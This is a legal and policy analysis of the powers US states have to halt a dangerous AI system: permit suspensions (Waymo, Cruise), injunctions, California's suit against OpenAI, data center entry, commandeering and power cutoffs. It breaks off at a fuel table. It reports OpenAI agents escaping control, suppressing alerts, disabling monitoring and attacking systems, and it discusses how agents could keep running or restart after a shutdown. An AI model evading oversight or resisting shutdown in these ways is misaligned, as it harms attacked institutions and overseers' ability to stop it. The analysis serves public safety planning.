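Tesla could defy the county for a while because it was already making cars and the county had to force it to stop. A company that needs a permit to operate has much more to lose by defying an order. The clearest example involving an AI system is California's recent treatment of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, though it did not announce the ban until November 17. The department found an "imminent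 hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

The California DMV didn't need an emergency declaration or a court order. The state's Vehicle Code requires companies to get the DMV's approval before they run driverless cars on public roads, and the DMV's regulations let it restrict or withdraw that approval. It added a condition to Waymo's permits instead of withdrawing them. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the freeway ban covers both the company's passenger permit and its driverless testing permit. The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo's cars can still use city streets, so the DMV stopped the dangerous activity without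 closing the business. An emergency order drafted overnight would be less likely to be that narrow.

The order also had effects outside California. The DMV has no authority over roads in Arizona or Florida, but Waymo suspended freeway trips in all its markets. It had been running them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

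Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, did much the same in 2023. On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

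The DMV took three weeks to act on Cruise and six days to act on Waymo, and differences in the available evidence probably explain much of the gap. The department said Cruise did not at first show it the video of the car dragging the woman. Cruise disputed this. Waymo's incidents happened in front of road crews and highway patrol officers, and another driver filmed one of them. In an AI incident inside a company's own systems, the company would hold the recording, as Cruise did.

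Most AI developers hold no permit that a state could suspend. Waymo needs a license from California to put a car on the road, but a company does not need one to train an AI model, release it or run it for customers. The expert panel that advised Newsom in November recommended emergency shutdown orders for developers and licenses for the auditors who test AI models, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Data centers need building and environmental permits, but those cover only the site.

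OpenAI comes closest to an exception. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to object, because a nonprofit controlled the company. Delaware's attorney general secured a condition allowing a safety committee of the nonprofit's board to halt a model's release. A state official can't make that decision for the committee, though. Halting a release would also have helped little in July, since OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

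States license many of the organizations that use AI. Hospitals, insurers, banks and electric companies answer to state regulators, who can tell them to stop using a system that endangers the public. If a hospital chain's AI system started issuing dangerous drug orders, the state health department could order the hospitals to stop using it, even if the department had no power over the developer. This may be the fastest way to deal with a failure in an essential service, as long as the provider can work without the system.

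### Asking a judge

Anyone can ask a court for an emergency order, but a state's attorney general has some advantages. The attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without having been harmed, can use consumer protection laws that expressly allow injunctions, and usually has a legal staff that has sued large companies before. Unlike a governor, the attorney general does not need an emergency declaration.

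The quickest tool is a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until both sides can argue their case. The state files a complaint, a request for the order and sworn statements about the danger. California's court rules normally require the state to notify the defendant by 10 a.m. on the previous court day, but a judge can waive the notice if waiting would cause serious harm. The order usually lasts two or three weeks at most. The judge then holds a hearing on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, and an injunction can stay in force until trial.

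To get a preliminary injunction, the state must show that it will probably win the case and that the harm it wants to prevent outweighs the harm to the defendant. California courts make this easier for public authorities. When a statute specifically provides for an injunction and the government is reasonably likely to win, the courts presume that the harm to the public is greater, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

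The wording of the order also affects whether it applies during an appeal. In California, an order to stop doing something generally stays in force while the defendant appeals, but an order to do something new is normally on hold until the appeal ends. An attorney general who needs to act quickly should therefore ask the judge to prohibit the developer from running a particular model rather than to require better safeguards.

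Companies with good lawyers can still delay enforcement long enough to avoid complying. In May 2020 California's attorney general and three cities sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on August 10 but delayed it for ten days to let the companies appeal. The companies said they would shut down in California when the injunction took effect, and on August 20 an appeals court put it on hold. The appeals court upheld the injunction in October, but in November voters approved a company-funded ballot measure that largely exempted Uber and Lyft. The companies never had to change their practices, although the state had won at every main stage of the case.

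### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, almost four months after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reported that Bonta's office had been investigating the attack for two months. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI deliberately left its public models' safeguards out of its experimental ones. It also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

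The complaint makes two kinds of claim. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, California's main consumer protection statute, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI told the public its tests were secure and closely watched when they were not. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint cites as evidence OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

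The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop conduct that interferes with the public's health, safety or use of property. Officials have traditionally used it against problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the case on the forum LessWrong, the state argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone in California with a device connected to the internet. California's suit treats the owners of the hacked systems and the wider public as the victims, while most of the other states' suits against OpenAI bring up the incidents mainly because of what its customers were told.

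OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single out OpenAI. It pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. This response may persuade a judge that an urgent order is unnecessary, but it does little to rebut the claim that earlier statements were false.

The deception claim is more conventional because it depends on what OpenAI said and did. The nuisance claim is less predictable. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims and held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses. Breaking into another company's computers also looks more like a traditional nuisance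 than selling a drug does, because the defendant's own activity caused the interference.

The state wants an injunction against the practices it calls unfair, an order that OpenAI remove the nuisance, repayment of money gained unfairly, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the more than 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to a little over $200,000 for each defendant. Counting one violation for each Californian who read a misleading statement would produce a far larger figure. Vinyas describes the requested injunction as somewhat underspecified. Other states have asked for remedies ranging from mandatory disclosure of incidents to a halt on new models until outsiders verify the safeguards.

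No ruling had been reported by early December. Even a successful suit of this kind can take many years. Local governments in California sued the paint companies in 2000 and settled in 2019. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that the case would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which seems right. The suit may still help in the meantime by forcing OpenAI to hand over documents it has withheld from investigators.

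A restraining order would not have helped much in July either, because the state had no company to name until OpenAI came forward, and by then OpenAI was already stopping the test runs. Emergency injunctions will be most useful when a developer knows that its system is causing harm and refuses to stop, or disputes that the system is responsible.

### A company that operates everywhere

The Waymo cars on California's freeways and Tesla's factory were both inside the state. An AI developer may have its staff in one state, its computers in several others and its customers everywhere, which gives its home state far more power over it than the other states have. A court order binds the defendant rather than a place, so a California judge can order a San Francisco company to stop running a model on servers in Texas, and can punish its executives for contempt if they refuse. A California governor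 could similarly argue that an emergency order to engineers in San Francisco governs conduct inside the state, even if the machines they control are outside it. No court has tested that argument on an AI company, and it is more open to challenge than a judge's authority over a local defendant.

Other states can sue the same company, but they usually have to limit what they ask for. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 to stop the company's practices "in the State of Florida". A company could comply with an order like that by blocking users in Florida. This would protect Floridians from a harmful chatbot, but it would not protect a Florida hospital under attack by agents running in another state, because those agents are not serving anyone in Florida.

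States can get around some of this by acting together. Attorneys general from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits shared lawyers and large identical passages but were filed separately. That took preparation that eight states would struggle to complete over a weekend. In an emergency, a call to California's attorney general would probably achieve more, at least for a developer based there.

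A small state's order can have national effects if the company would rather stop everywhere than explain why a system is too dangerous for one state but safe for the others. Waymo and Cruise both stopped nationwide when only California had acted, but they had unusually strong reasons to. They needed the trust of regulators and passengers in every city they served, and the same software drove all their cars. A nationwide pause would be much more expensive for an AI developer with business customers under contract. The developer might still stop if the danger were obvious, but a governor could not count on that in the first hours, when the evidence is likely to be in dispute.

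## Entering, closing or taking over a data center

A state that cannot get an AI company to stop may still have some of the company's machines inside its borders. Police can seal off a data center, fire officials can evacuate it, a judge can let officers search it, and in many states the governor can take it over. A data center on federal land may be outside their authority. Legislators wrote these powers for places that are dangerous or useful in themselves, such as a burning warehouse or a hotel that could house evacuees. In an AI incident, the building is usually safe, and the danger comes from what its computers are doing to people elsewhere.

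### Sealing off the site

Police in California can close a disaster area without a governor's declaration. *Section 409.5* of the California Penal Code (2024) lets officers rope off or guard an area when a flood, fire, explosion, accident or "other disaster" threatens public health or safety. Anyone who enters without permission and stays after a warning commits a misdemeanor. Reporters may still enter. Ranchers with a livestock pass may too, unless officers think it is unsafe for them.

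The section covers only the area "where the menace exists". If agents running in Santa Clara are attacking a hospital in Fresno, the company's lawyers could argue that the menace is in Fresno. A judge would probably let a short closure stand anyway, but it would achieve little, because the servers would keep running and the police might keep out the technicians who could disconnect them. A cordon is more useful for protecting the site while technicians work, or for stopping anyone from removing hardware.

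### Fire officials

Data centers store batteries and diesel fuel, so fire officials have good reason to inspect them. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 110 Unsafe conditions* lets a fire official order everyone to leave immediately because of an unsafe structure, inadequate exits, explosives or toxic fumes. Nobody may go back in without the official's permission, and anyone who "continues any operation" after the order violates the code. A strict official might apply that phrase to servers left running in an empty building.

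However, the dangers on Virginia's list are all physical, so it does not cover an AI system that is hacking into hospitals. The *Unsafe buildings* section of the Snohomish County Code, in Washington State, similarly lets the fire marshal deal with a hazard on the spot only if it violates the county's fire rules. An official who used a minor battery violation as a pretext for stopping an AI model would probably lose in court. Fire law would help if the incident itself created a physical hazard, for example if an AI agent tampered with a site's cooling until the batteries overheated.

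### Warrants and urgent danger

Officers who want to search a business normally need a warrant or the owner's permission. In 1967 the US Supreme Court applied this rule even to a fire inspector checking a locked commercial warehouse. Inspectors can get a warrant more easily than detectives because they don't have to suspect a crime. In a related ruling the same day, the court did not rule out inspections without a warrant in emergencies, citing its 1908 decision on Chicago's power to seize rotten food.

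The most recent ruling on emergency entry, the US Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026), concerned a home. Police entered the house of a man who had threatened suicide and might already have shot himself. The justices ruled unanimously that the officers needed only an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that he faced serious danger. They added that such an entry does not entitle officers to search further than the emergency requires.

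In an AI incident the people in danger would be outside the building, perhaps in a hospital 200 miles away, so the ruling does not directly apply. Other precedents allow entry without a warrant to stop someone from destroying evidence, and courts protect businesses less than homes. Police with solid evidence of an attack in progress would therefore have a fair argument for entering without one. They should still call a judge if they have an hour to spare, because judges can approve warrants by telephone and a court reviewing the entry later would ask why they hadn't called.

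### Commandeering

To control the machines rather than just inspect them, a governor would have to commandeer them. In a state of emergency, California's Government Code section 8572 lets the governor "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel deemed by him necessary" and requires the state to "pay the reasonable value thereof". The governor may not commandeer a newspaper, a newspaper wire service, or a radio or television station. If no other means of communication is available, the governor may use a wire service, but must pay for it and interfere as little as possible with the news.

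The California clause has not changed since 1970, and its exemption does not mention websites or the companies that host them. An AI developer would have little basis for claiming to be a newspaper, but a shared data center might well host a newspaper's website or a television station's streaming service. A publisher could then argue that taking the whole building amounts to taking the newspaper.

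Section 418.017 of the Texas Government Code lets the governor "commandeer or use any private property" when he judges that a disaster requires it, subject to the compensation rules in the code's *Emergency Management* chapter. The wording dates from 1987 and, unlike California's, does not mention personnel. A Texas governor could therefore use the clause to take a company's servers but not to make its engineers run them. California's power to commandeer personnel is untested on a software company's staff, and an engineer who objected would have serious constitutional arguments.

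Local officials in Texas have less power. Attorney General Ken Paxton concluded in *KP-0304*, a 2020 opinion, that the section on local disasters does not by itself let a mayor or county judge commandeer property. He added in a footnote that the governor could authorize local officials to do so as his agents. The governor could include that authorization in the disaster declaration.

### New York's ventilators

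New York's attempt to move ventilators in April 2020 shows how such powers can work under pressure. The state expected its stockpile to run out within days. On April 3, Governor Cuomo announced that he would sign an order letting the state take unused ventilators and protective equipment from hospitals, and that he was willing to send the National Guard to do it. Hospital executives and politicians upstate objected immediately.

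Cuomo never signed that order, as Ramos (2020) explained in the PolitiFact fact-check *Hochul rewrites history with ventilator claim*. On April 7 he signed a softer one, *Continuing Temporary Suspension and Modification of Laws Relating to the Disaster Emergency* (2020), which did not mention the Guard. It required anyone holding medical equipment in the state to report it to the health department. The department could "shift" items that a hospital did not need in the short term to a hospital in urgent need, but then had to return them or pay the market price. The law firm Hodgson Russ noted in *Governor Cuomo Orders Reporting Certain Medical Equipment Located in New York State* (2020) that the order did not discuss payment for the time an owner went without the equipment.

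The state does not appear to have taken any ventilators by force. In the week after his announcement, Cuomo said that none had moved from upstate hospitals, according to WNBF's *Ventilators Yet to be Relocated from Upstate Hospitals*. Donations helped, with China's government and the state of Oregon giving 1,140 machines, according to New York NOW's *Cuomo responds to backlash over order to shift upstate ventilators*. The Altamont Enterprise's *Governor says curve has flattened, calls for more federal funding* reported that a nursing home near Schenectady offered to lend 35 and that Cuomo returned them himself on Easter morning. Kathy Hochul, then lieutenant governor and now governor, told a television station that Cuomo had only ever asked hospitals to share voluntarily, a claim PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire".

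California had a similar experience. In March 2020 Newsom prepared to commandeer hotels and medical buildings, but the state ended up renting them.

The threat of seizure under the New York plan may have made some owners more generous. But ventilators were easy to seize and put to use because they are portable and easy to count, and the hospitals receiving them already had staff who could run them. None of this is true of AI servers. The plan's reporting requirement would work better for data centers. A governor could order every data center operator in the state to report within hours whether a named model was running on its machines, and that information would be more useful than control of the building. A New York governor would now need a different legal basis, because Cuomo relied on a power to issue directives, which the legislature took back in 2021.

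### What the state must pay

The US Constitution requires governments to pay just compensation when they take private property for public use. Even brief physical control counts as a taking. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property from farms by letting union organizers onto them for up to three hours a day. A state that ran a data center for a weekend would almost certainly have to compensate its owner.

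A state usually owes the owner nothing if it only orders a shutdown. Courts rejected most claims for compensation over pandemic closures. In 2020 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the governor's closure orders and, partly because the closures were temporary, rejected a claim for compensation. This gives a governor a strong financial reason to order a shutdown rather than commandeer a site. At $2 an hour per chip, roughly what some cloud companies charged in 2025, rent on a site with 100,000 AI chips would be about $4.8 million a day.

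Under an exception called public necessity, the government does not have to pay for property it destroys to prevent an imminent disaster. During the Second World War, the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila before Japanese troops could capture them. It paid the oil companies for the fuel it had used but not for the terminals, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed no more. The scope of the exception is still disputed. In 2020, police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while trying to capture a fugitive inside. A federal appeals court held that the US Constitution did not entitle her to payment, because the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024, though two justices wrote that the question was important and unresolved.

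By the same reasoning, a state that destroyed servers to stop an attack might owe nothing under the US Constitution. Its own statutes may be more generous. In California, *Government Code section 8652* covers property that the governor takes or damages, but the owner must file a claim first. In Texas, *Compensation for Services and Property* allows payment for property that the governor or the state's disaster forces ordered used or destroyed, but only for what exceeds the help that the chapter expects people to give in a disaster. Lawyers could dispute how much unpaid help that means for a cloud company.

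### Acting before a hearing

The owner's hearing, like payment, can come after the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that lets inspectors stop a coal mine immediately if it poses an imminent danger to the public. Mine owners objected that they had no chance to be heard first. The court ruled against them because the danger called for swift action, the statute told inspectors fairly precisely when they could act, and an owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. Evidence that inspectors had sometimes made mistakes was not enough to strike down the law.

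State emergency statutes would do worse on the last two points. Few specify when a governor may close a particular business, and most have no fast procedure for the owner to object. A governor can make up for much of this in the order by stating the evidence, naming the system, and offering a hearing within two or three days before an official who had no part in the decision. A legislature could do better by writing the same terms into law, applied to an AI system instead of the mine.

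### Police at a shared building

Suppose that on a Saturday night, AI agents are encrypting the records of a hospital group in California's Central Valley. The hospitals' security firm traces the commands to a network address belonging to a cloud company, whose nearest building is in Santa Clara. Investigators get a warrant by telephone and arrive there with police at 2 a.m.

Staff at the data center cannot tell investigators much. In many shared data centers, a landlord runs the power and cooling while tenants keep their own servers in locked cages. The landlord can open the front door but generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's cage. If a cloud company runs the building itself, the night staff are there to replace failed parts and rarely know which customer is using which server. This changes constantly, because software divides each server among several customers and moves their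 work around. A large model also runs on many chips at once. The company's control system holds the record that links a network address to a customer and a machine, but the engineers who can read it may be in Seattle or Dublin. They may find that the agents are running in another state.

If the agents are in Santa Clara, the investigators could still turn everything off. Cutting the grid supply would only start the generators, but many computer rooms have an emergency shutoff switch for firefighters. Using it would also shut down every other customer's systems in the room, possibly including a pharmacy chain's, another hospital's patient records and a county's ambulance dispatch software. Well-run services switch to a second site within minutes, but others have none, and the police cannot tell which are which by looking at the racks. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data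 center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 online systems out of service. The fire destroyed only about 100 of them, but many were offline for weeks.

Cutting the power would also destroy evidence in the servers' working memory, which could include the agents' instructions, stolen passwords and the only record of where else the agents are running. Meanwhile, the customer's software might restart the agents at another site.

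The cloud company's engineers can act much more narrowly by suspending the customer's account at every site, blocking its traffic, and saving a copy of the memory for investigators. They can do this remotely in minutes once they accept that the account is attacking a hospital. Large cloud companies have staff who answer urgent police requests around the clock. The state would probably help most that night by calling those staff and sending them the hospital's logs.

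Commandeering the building would not change this. The governor could legally use the machines but would not have the passwords, and the company's engineers could still lock everyone out remotely from another state. The state would depend on those engineers even more if it wanted to keep an AI system running, for instance because a hospital chain needed that system to order drugs and the operator had gone bankrupt or abandoned it.

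Entering a data center would make sense if the operator refused to act or nobody could find it. The best case for entry is a small firm running an open-weight model on its own servers in a rented warehouse, because one visit could stop the whole operation. A site that serves only one AI developer is also easier to shut down, since no other customers, such as hospitals, would lose service. Entry would matter most if the operator lost control of its own machines, as OpenAI did with a research cluster in July. If engineers could not trust remote commands, technicians would have to unplug the cables by hand, and police could secure the site while they worked.

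### Orders about new data centers

Governors have been much more willing to act against unbuilt data centers. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country. The order pauses certain state environmental permits for new or expanded data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, if the developers had not completed their applications by that day, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). Large projects had been accumulating, with more than 12 gigawatts of pending requests for grid connections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

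The pause lasts until the state has studied the industry's effects on the grid, water and air. The governor's office expects this to take up to a year, though the order sets no deadline. The order exempts sites used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

Hochul chose an executive order because it was fast. Legislators had already passed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), but her staff thought it needed more negotiation, Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* reported. She could act alone because she was instructing her own environmental agency, not a company, so the order does nothing to a site that is already running. The agency can withhold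 a permit that a developer still needs, but a running site needs no new permits until it expands. To stop it, the agency would have to suspend an existing permit, which covers things like generator exhaust and water, not software.

Governors' orders in Utah and Virginia set standards that can improve a data center over several years, but they do not give officials a way to stop one over a weekend. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, acted after protests over Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre campus that could eventually use 9 gigawatts. His order sets eight principles on matters such as water, wildlife and electricity rates, and requires the developers to apply for new permits each time they expand, according to The Next Web's *A 9-gigawatt data centre outraged a Utah community*. Virginia's Governor Spanberger tightened data center standards in September, as Teale (2026) reported in *Governors take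 major actions on AI*.

Utah's approach could still help indirectly in an emergency, because a company that needs a new state permit for each phase has a reason to answer the governor's call at any hour. Utah could strengthen that incentive by requiring a 24-hour contact and a tested procedure for isolating customers before it grants the next permit.

### The right to compute

Some legislatures have instead restricted what officials may do to data centers. A West Virginia law bars counties and cities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Because the law is about creating data centers, it probably doesn't stop a sheriff or fire marshal from acting at one that is already running.

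Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 also limits how state and local governments can restrict owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Any such restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the test the US Supreme Court applied when it blocked New York's limits on religious services. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, promotes a version of the act, and lawmakers in other states have introduced similar bills.

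The act has no general exception for emergencies. Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances that data center buildings cause. The list is not exhaustive, and a court would surely accept stopping an attack on hospitals as a compelling interest.

Montana officials would have a harder time showing that their order was narrow enough. The act would hardly protect the account running the agents, because breaking into hospitals is not a lawful purpose, but it would protect the other customers in the building. If police in Billings switched off a shared site, they would need a good reason for not having the operator suspend only that account, such as that the operator had refused or had not answered the phone.

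The Montana act requires a company that lets an AI system control a critical facility to adopt a risk management policy that takes account of recognized standards, and the company may do so after the system is already in use. Some accounts say the act includes a shutdown requirement for AI systems that run critical infrastructure, but the duty in the enacted law is weaker. A good policy would include a way for staff to take over by hand, which a utility would need in an AI-caused blackout. The act does not give any state official the power to order the system off.

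## Cutting electricity to a data center

Police at a data center can't easily tell which machines to stop, so a governor might prefer to cut the electricity from outside. Utilities disconnect customers every working day, and in a power shortage they can black out districts within minutes. The rules for these cutoffs cover unpaid bills, dangerous wiring and shortages, but very little law covers cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

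### Who can order a disconnection

Texas has the simplest chain of command because most of its grid lies within the state. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), answers to the state's Public Utility Commission, and the governor appoints the commissioners.

| Link | What it can normally order | For what purpose | Authority to stop what a customer computes |
|---|---|---|---|
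| Governor | Emergency orders | Any declared emergency | Arguable, and stronger in some states than others |
| Utility commission | Rules and orders for utilities | Reliable service at fair prices | No express power |
| Grid operator | Load shedding by utilities | Keeping supply and demand in balance | None |
| Utility | Disconnection of its own customers | Nonpayment, tampering, dangerous conditions | No express power |
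| Substation | Nothing on its own | Carries out the control room's instructions | None |

Governors have more influence over data centers that are still waiting for power. In August 2026 Governor Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center request to connect to the Texas grid. Projects could lose grid access if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Abbott could not use that threat against a site already running.

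To cut power to a running data center, a governor would need to issue an emergency order to the utility. California's governor has the strongest basis for such an order because the state's whole police power covers utilities. Virginia's governor has power over the use and sale of services and resources, which fits electricity well, though the statute ties that power to emergency programs. A Texas governor would have to improvise with more general powers. The power to commandeer private property could extend to a utility's switches, and the disaster act lets the governor use the resources of local governments, which would include the city-owned utilities in Austin and San Antonio. Some states have separate energy emergency laws, such as Washington's, which lets the governor curtail energy use. Those laws respond to shortages, so they may not apply to an AI incident that happens when power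 is plentiful.

The commission mostly works through rules and hearings, but Texas law also lets it issue emergency orders, without first holding a hearing, against conduct that endangers the public. Legislators wrote this authority for companies in the electricity business, so it probably doesn't cover a data center that only buys electricity.

The grid operator can act fastest but has the narrowest purpose. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that federal law makes mandatory. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), an emergency order from May, quotes the relevant ones. Each part of the grid has a "reliability coordinator", which has the highest authority over its safe operation and is the only body that can declare an energy emergency alert there. At the third and most serious level, the operator has used its other resources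 and may have utilities cut power to some customers ("shed load"). The standards do not require the operator to judge what customers do with their electricity.

The utility's own rules come closest to covering an AI incident. In Texas, a utility may disconnect a customer without notice if it knows of a dangerous condition. The rule is meant for hazards like faulty equipment, and a utility that applied it to a cyberattack would risk a large damages claim from one of its biggest customers. The utility's lawyers would want a written order from the governor or a judge first.

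Once the utility agrees, a control room operator can cut power to a large data center in seconds by opening its breakers remotely. A large data center usually has its own substation, fed by two or more lines, so the cut affects nobody else on the grid. A small firm with servers in a rented warehouse may share a line with its neighbors, in which case the utility would have to send a crew to disconnect the building.

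### Cutting power to stop what someone is doing

The closest precedent is from Los Angeles, where Mayor Eric Garcetti threatened in March 2020 to cut off water and power to nonessential businesses that refused to close. In August he extended the threat to houses that hosted large parties. Two weeks later the city disconnected a house in the Hollywood Hills rented by several TikTok stars, to stop the parties rather than to deal with an electricity shortage.

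The mayor could cut the power easily because Los Angeles owns its utility. The house also had no industrial generators, and disconnecting it did little harm to anyone else. No appeals court seems to have ruled on whether the mayor had the power to do this, so the case shows only that an official can cut off electricity this way in practice.

Before the pandemic, Los Angeles passed an ordinance letting its utility disconnect unlicensed cannabis shops. A state could pass a similar law for data centers, specifying what conduct allows disconnection, which official decides, and the customer's right to object. The emergency statutes in California, Texas, New York and Virginia contain no such clause, so a governor there would have to rely on general language, and a utility could reasonably hesitate to obey.

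### Load shedding in February 2021

A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 showed how quickly, and on what scale, utilities can cut power. Freezing weather disabled power plants and the gas supply many of them relied on, as demand for heating rose. At about 1:20 a.m. on February 15, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts (MW).

It was not enough. The US grid runs at 60 cycles per second, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. In Texas it fell to about 59.3 and stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, many generators would have disconnected to protect themselves, and the state could have been without power for weeks. ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW within about an hour of the first order, and 20,000 MW by that evening. Load shedding lasted about 70 hours, until just before midnight on Wednesday. More than 4.5 million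 homes and businesses lost power. Hundreds of people died of hypothermia or while trying to keep warm, according to a review quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*.

ERCOT gave each utility a share of the total cut, and the utilities' own control rooms disconnected neighborhood lines, trying to spare those that served hospitals and other critical sites. The utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but the cuts were so large that they had few other lines to switch off, and some homes had no power for days.

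A 100 MW data center would have been half of 1 percent of the peak cut, so utilities have the equipment and experience to disconnect one. But in 2021 they mistakenly cut power to gas facilities that supplied power plants, partly because nobody had registered those sites as critical, and this made the shortage worse. Operators who disconnected a shared data center at a governor's request would know even less about which hospitals and ambulance dispatchers depended on it.

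### Texas Senate Bill 6

The storm and a surge of data center projects led Texas to pass the country's most detailed law on cutting power to large customers, which Abbott signed in June 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* is about protecting the grid, though many people called it the "kill switch" bill. It has two main tools for cutting a data center's demand.

The first tool is the cutoff equipment. Before a customer can connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, its utility must have a protocol for curtailing its power "during firm load shed", including any equipment needed. Firm load shed means cutting off customers who pay for uninterrupted service, as happened in 2021. The law does not specify the equipment or who controls it. The utility must confer with the customer, where feasible, to coordinate the reduction.

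This duty covers only loads connected after December 31, 2025, so it excludes data centers that were already running. It also exempts critical natural gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers", meaning plants where losing power would endanger life on the premises. A data center would rarely qualify, even if it ran a hospital's software, because the patients are elsewhere.

The second tool covers backup power at sites that request a new or expanded connection of more than 75 MW, a threshold the commission may lower. These sites must tell the utility about backup generators that can meet at least half of their demand. When ERCOT has used its other market tools in a shortage, it may have the utility require these customers to either run their generators or reduce their load, so a customer may choose to keep computing on diesel. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays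 customers with loads of 75 MW or more to cut back, but it must give them at least 24 hours' notice.

The rule on cutoff equipment depends on the voltage and the connection date. The 75 MW figure does not limit it, although summaries of the law often conflate the two.

By late 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas had turned much of the law into detailed rules, after dividing the work into several projects (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025). In September it adopted the main rule on connecting large loads, which dropped a nonrefundable fee from the March proposal and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). It had already adopted a separate rule, *16 TAC §25.205*, on data centers beside existing power plants.

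In July the commission also approved "ride-through" rules, which require data centers to stay connected through brief grid disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Two years earlier, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia had caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at almost the same moment. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, and operators had to reduce generation quickly. A governor disconnecting a very large site should therefore have the utility warn the grid operator and, if possible, reduce the load in steps.

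ERCOT cannot use the cutoff equipment against an AI system when the grid is healthy, because the statute allows curtailment only during firm load shed. The equipment could still help if a governor had some other legal basis for an order, because the utility would already have the controls and a written procedure for that site. Other states could require the same equipment and also allow its use under a lawful emergency order about the customer's own operations.

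### What keeps a disconnected data center running

An AI system may keep running after the state cuts grid power to its data center. Batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and operators design the buildings to make this switch automatically.

Most large data centers store enough generator fuel for one to three days. How long it lasts depends on how much power the site uses, since a large diesel generator burns about 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour it produces. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and has 60 generators of 2.5 MW each, with 336,000 gallons in its tanks. The generators can supply 150 MW, enough to carry the whole load even if a few fail. They burn about 7,000 gallons an hour, so the tanks last 48 hours.

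| Load the operator keeps running | Fuel burned per hour | Running time on stored fuel |
|---|---|---|
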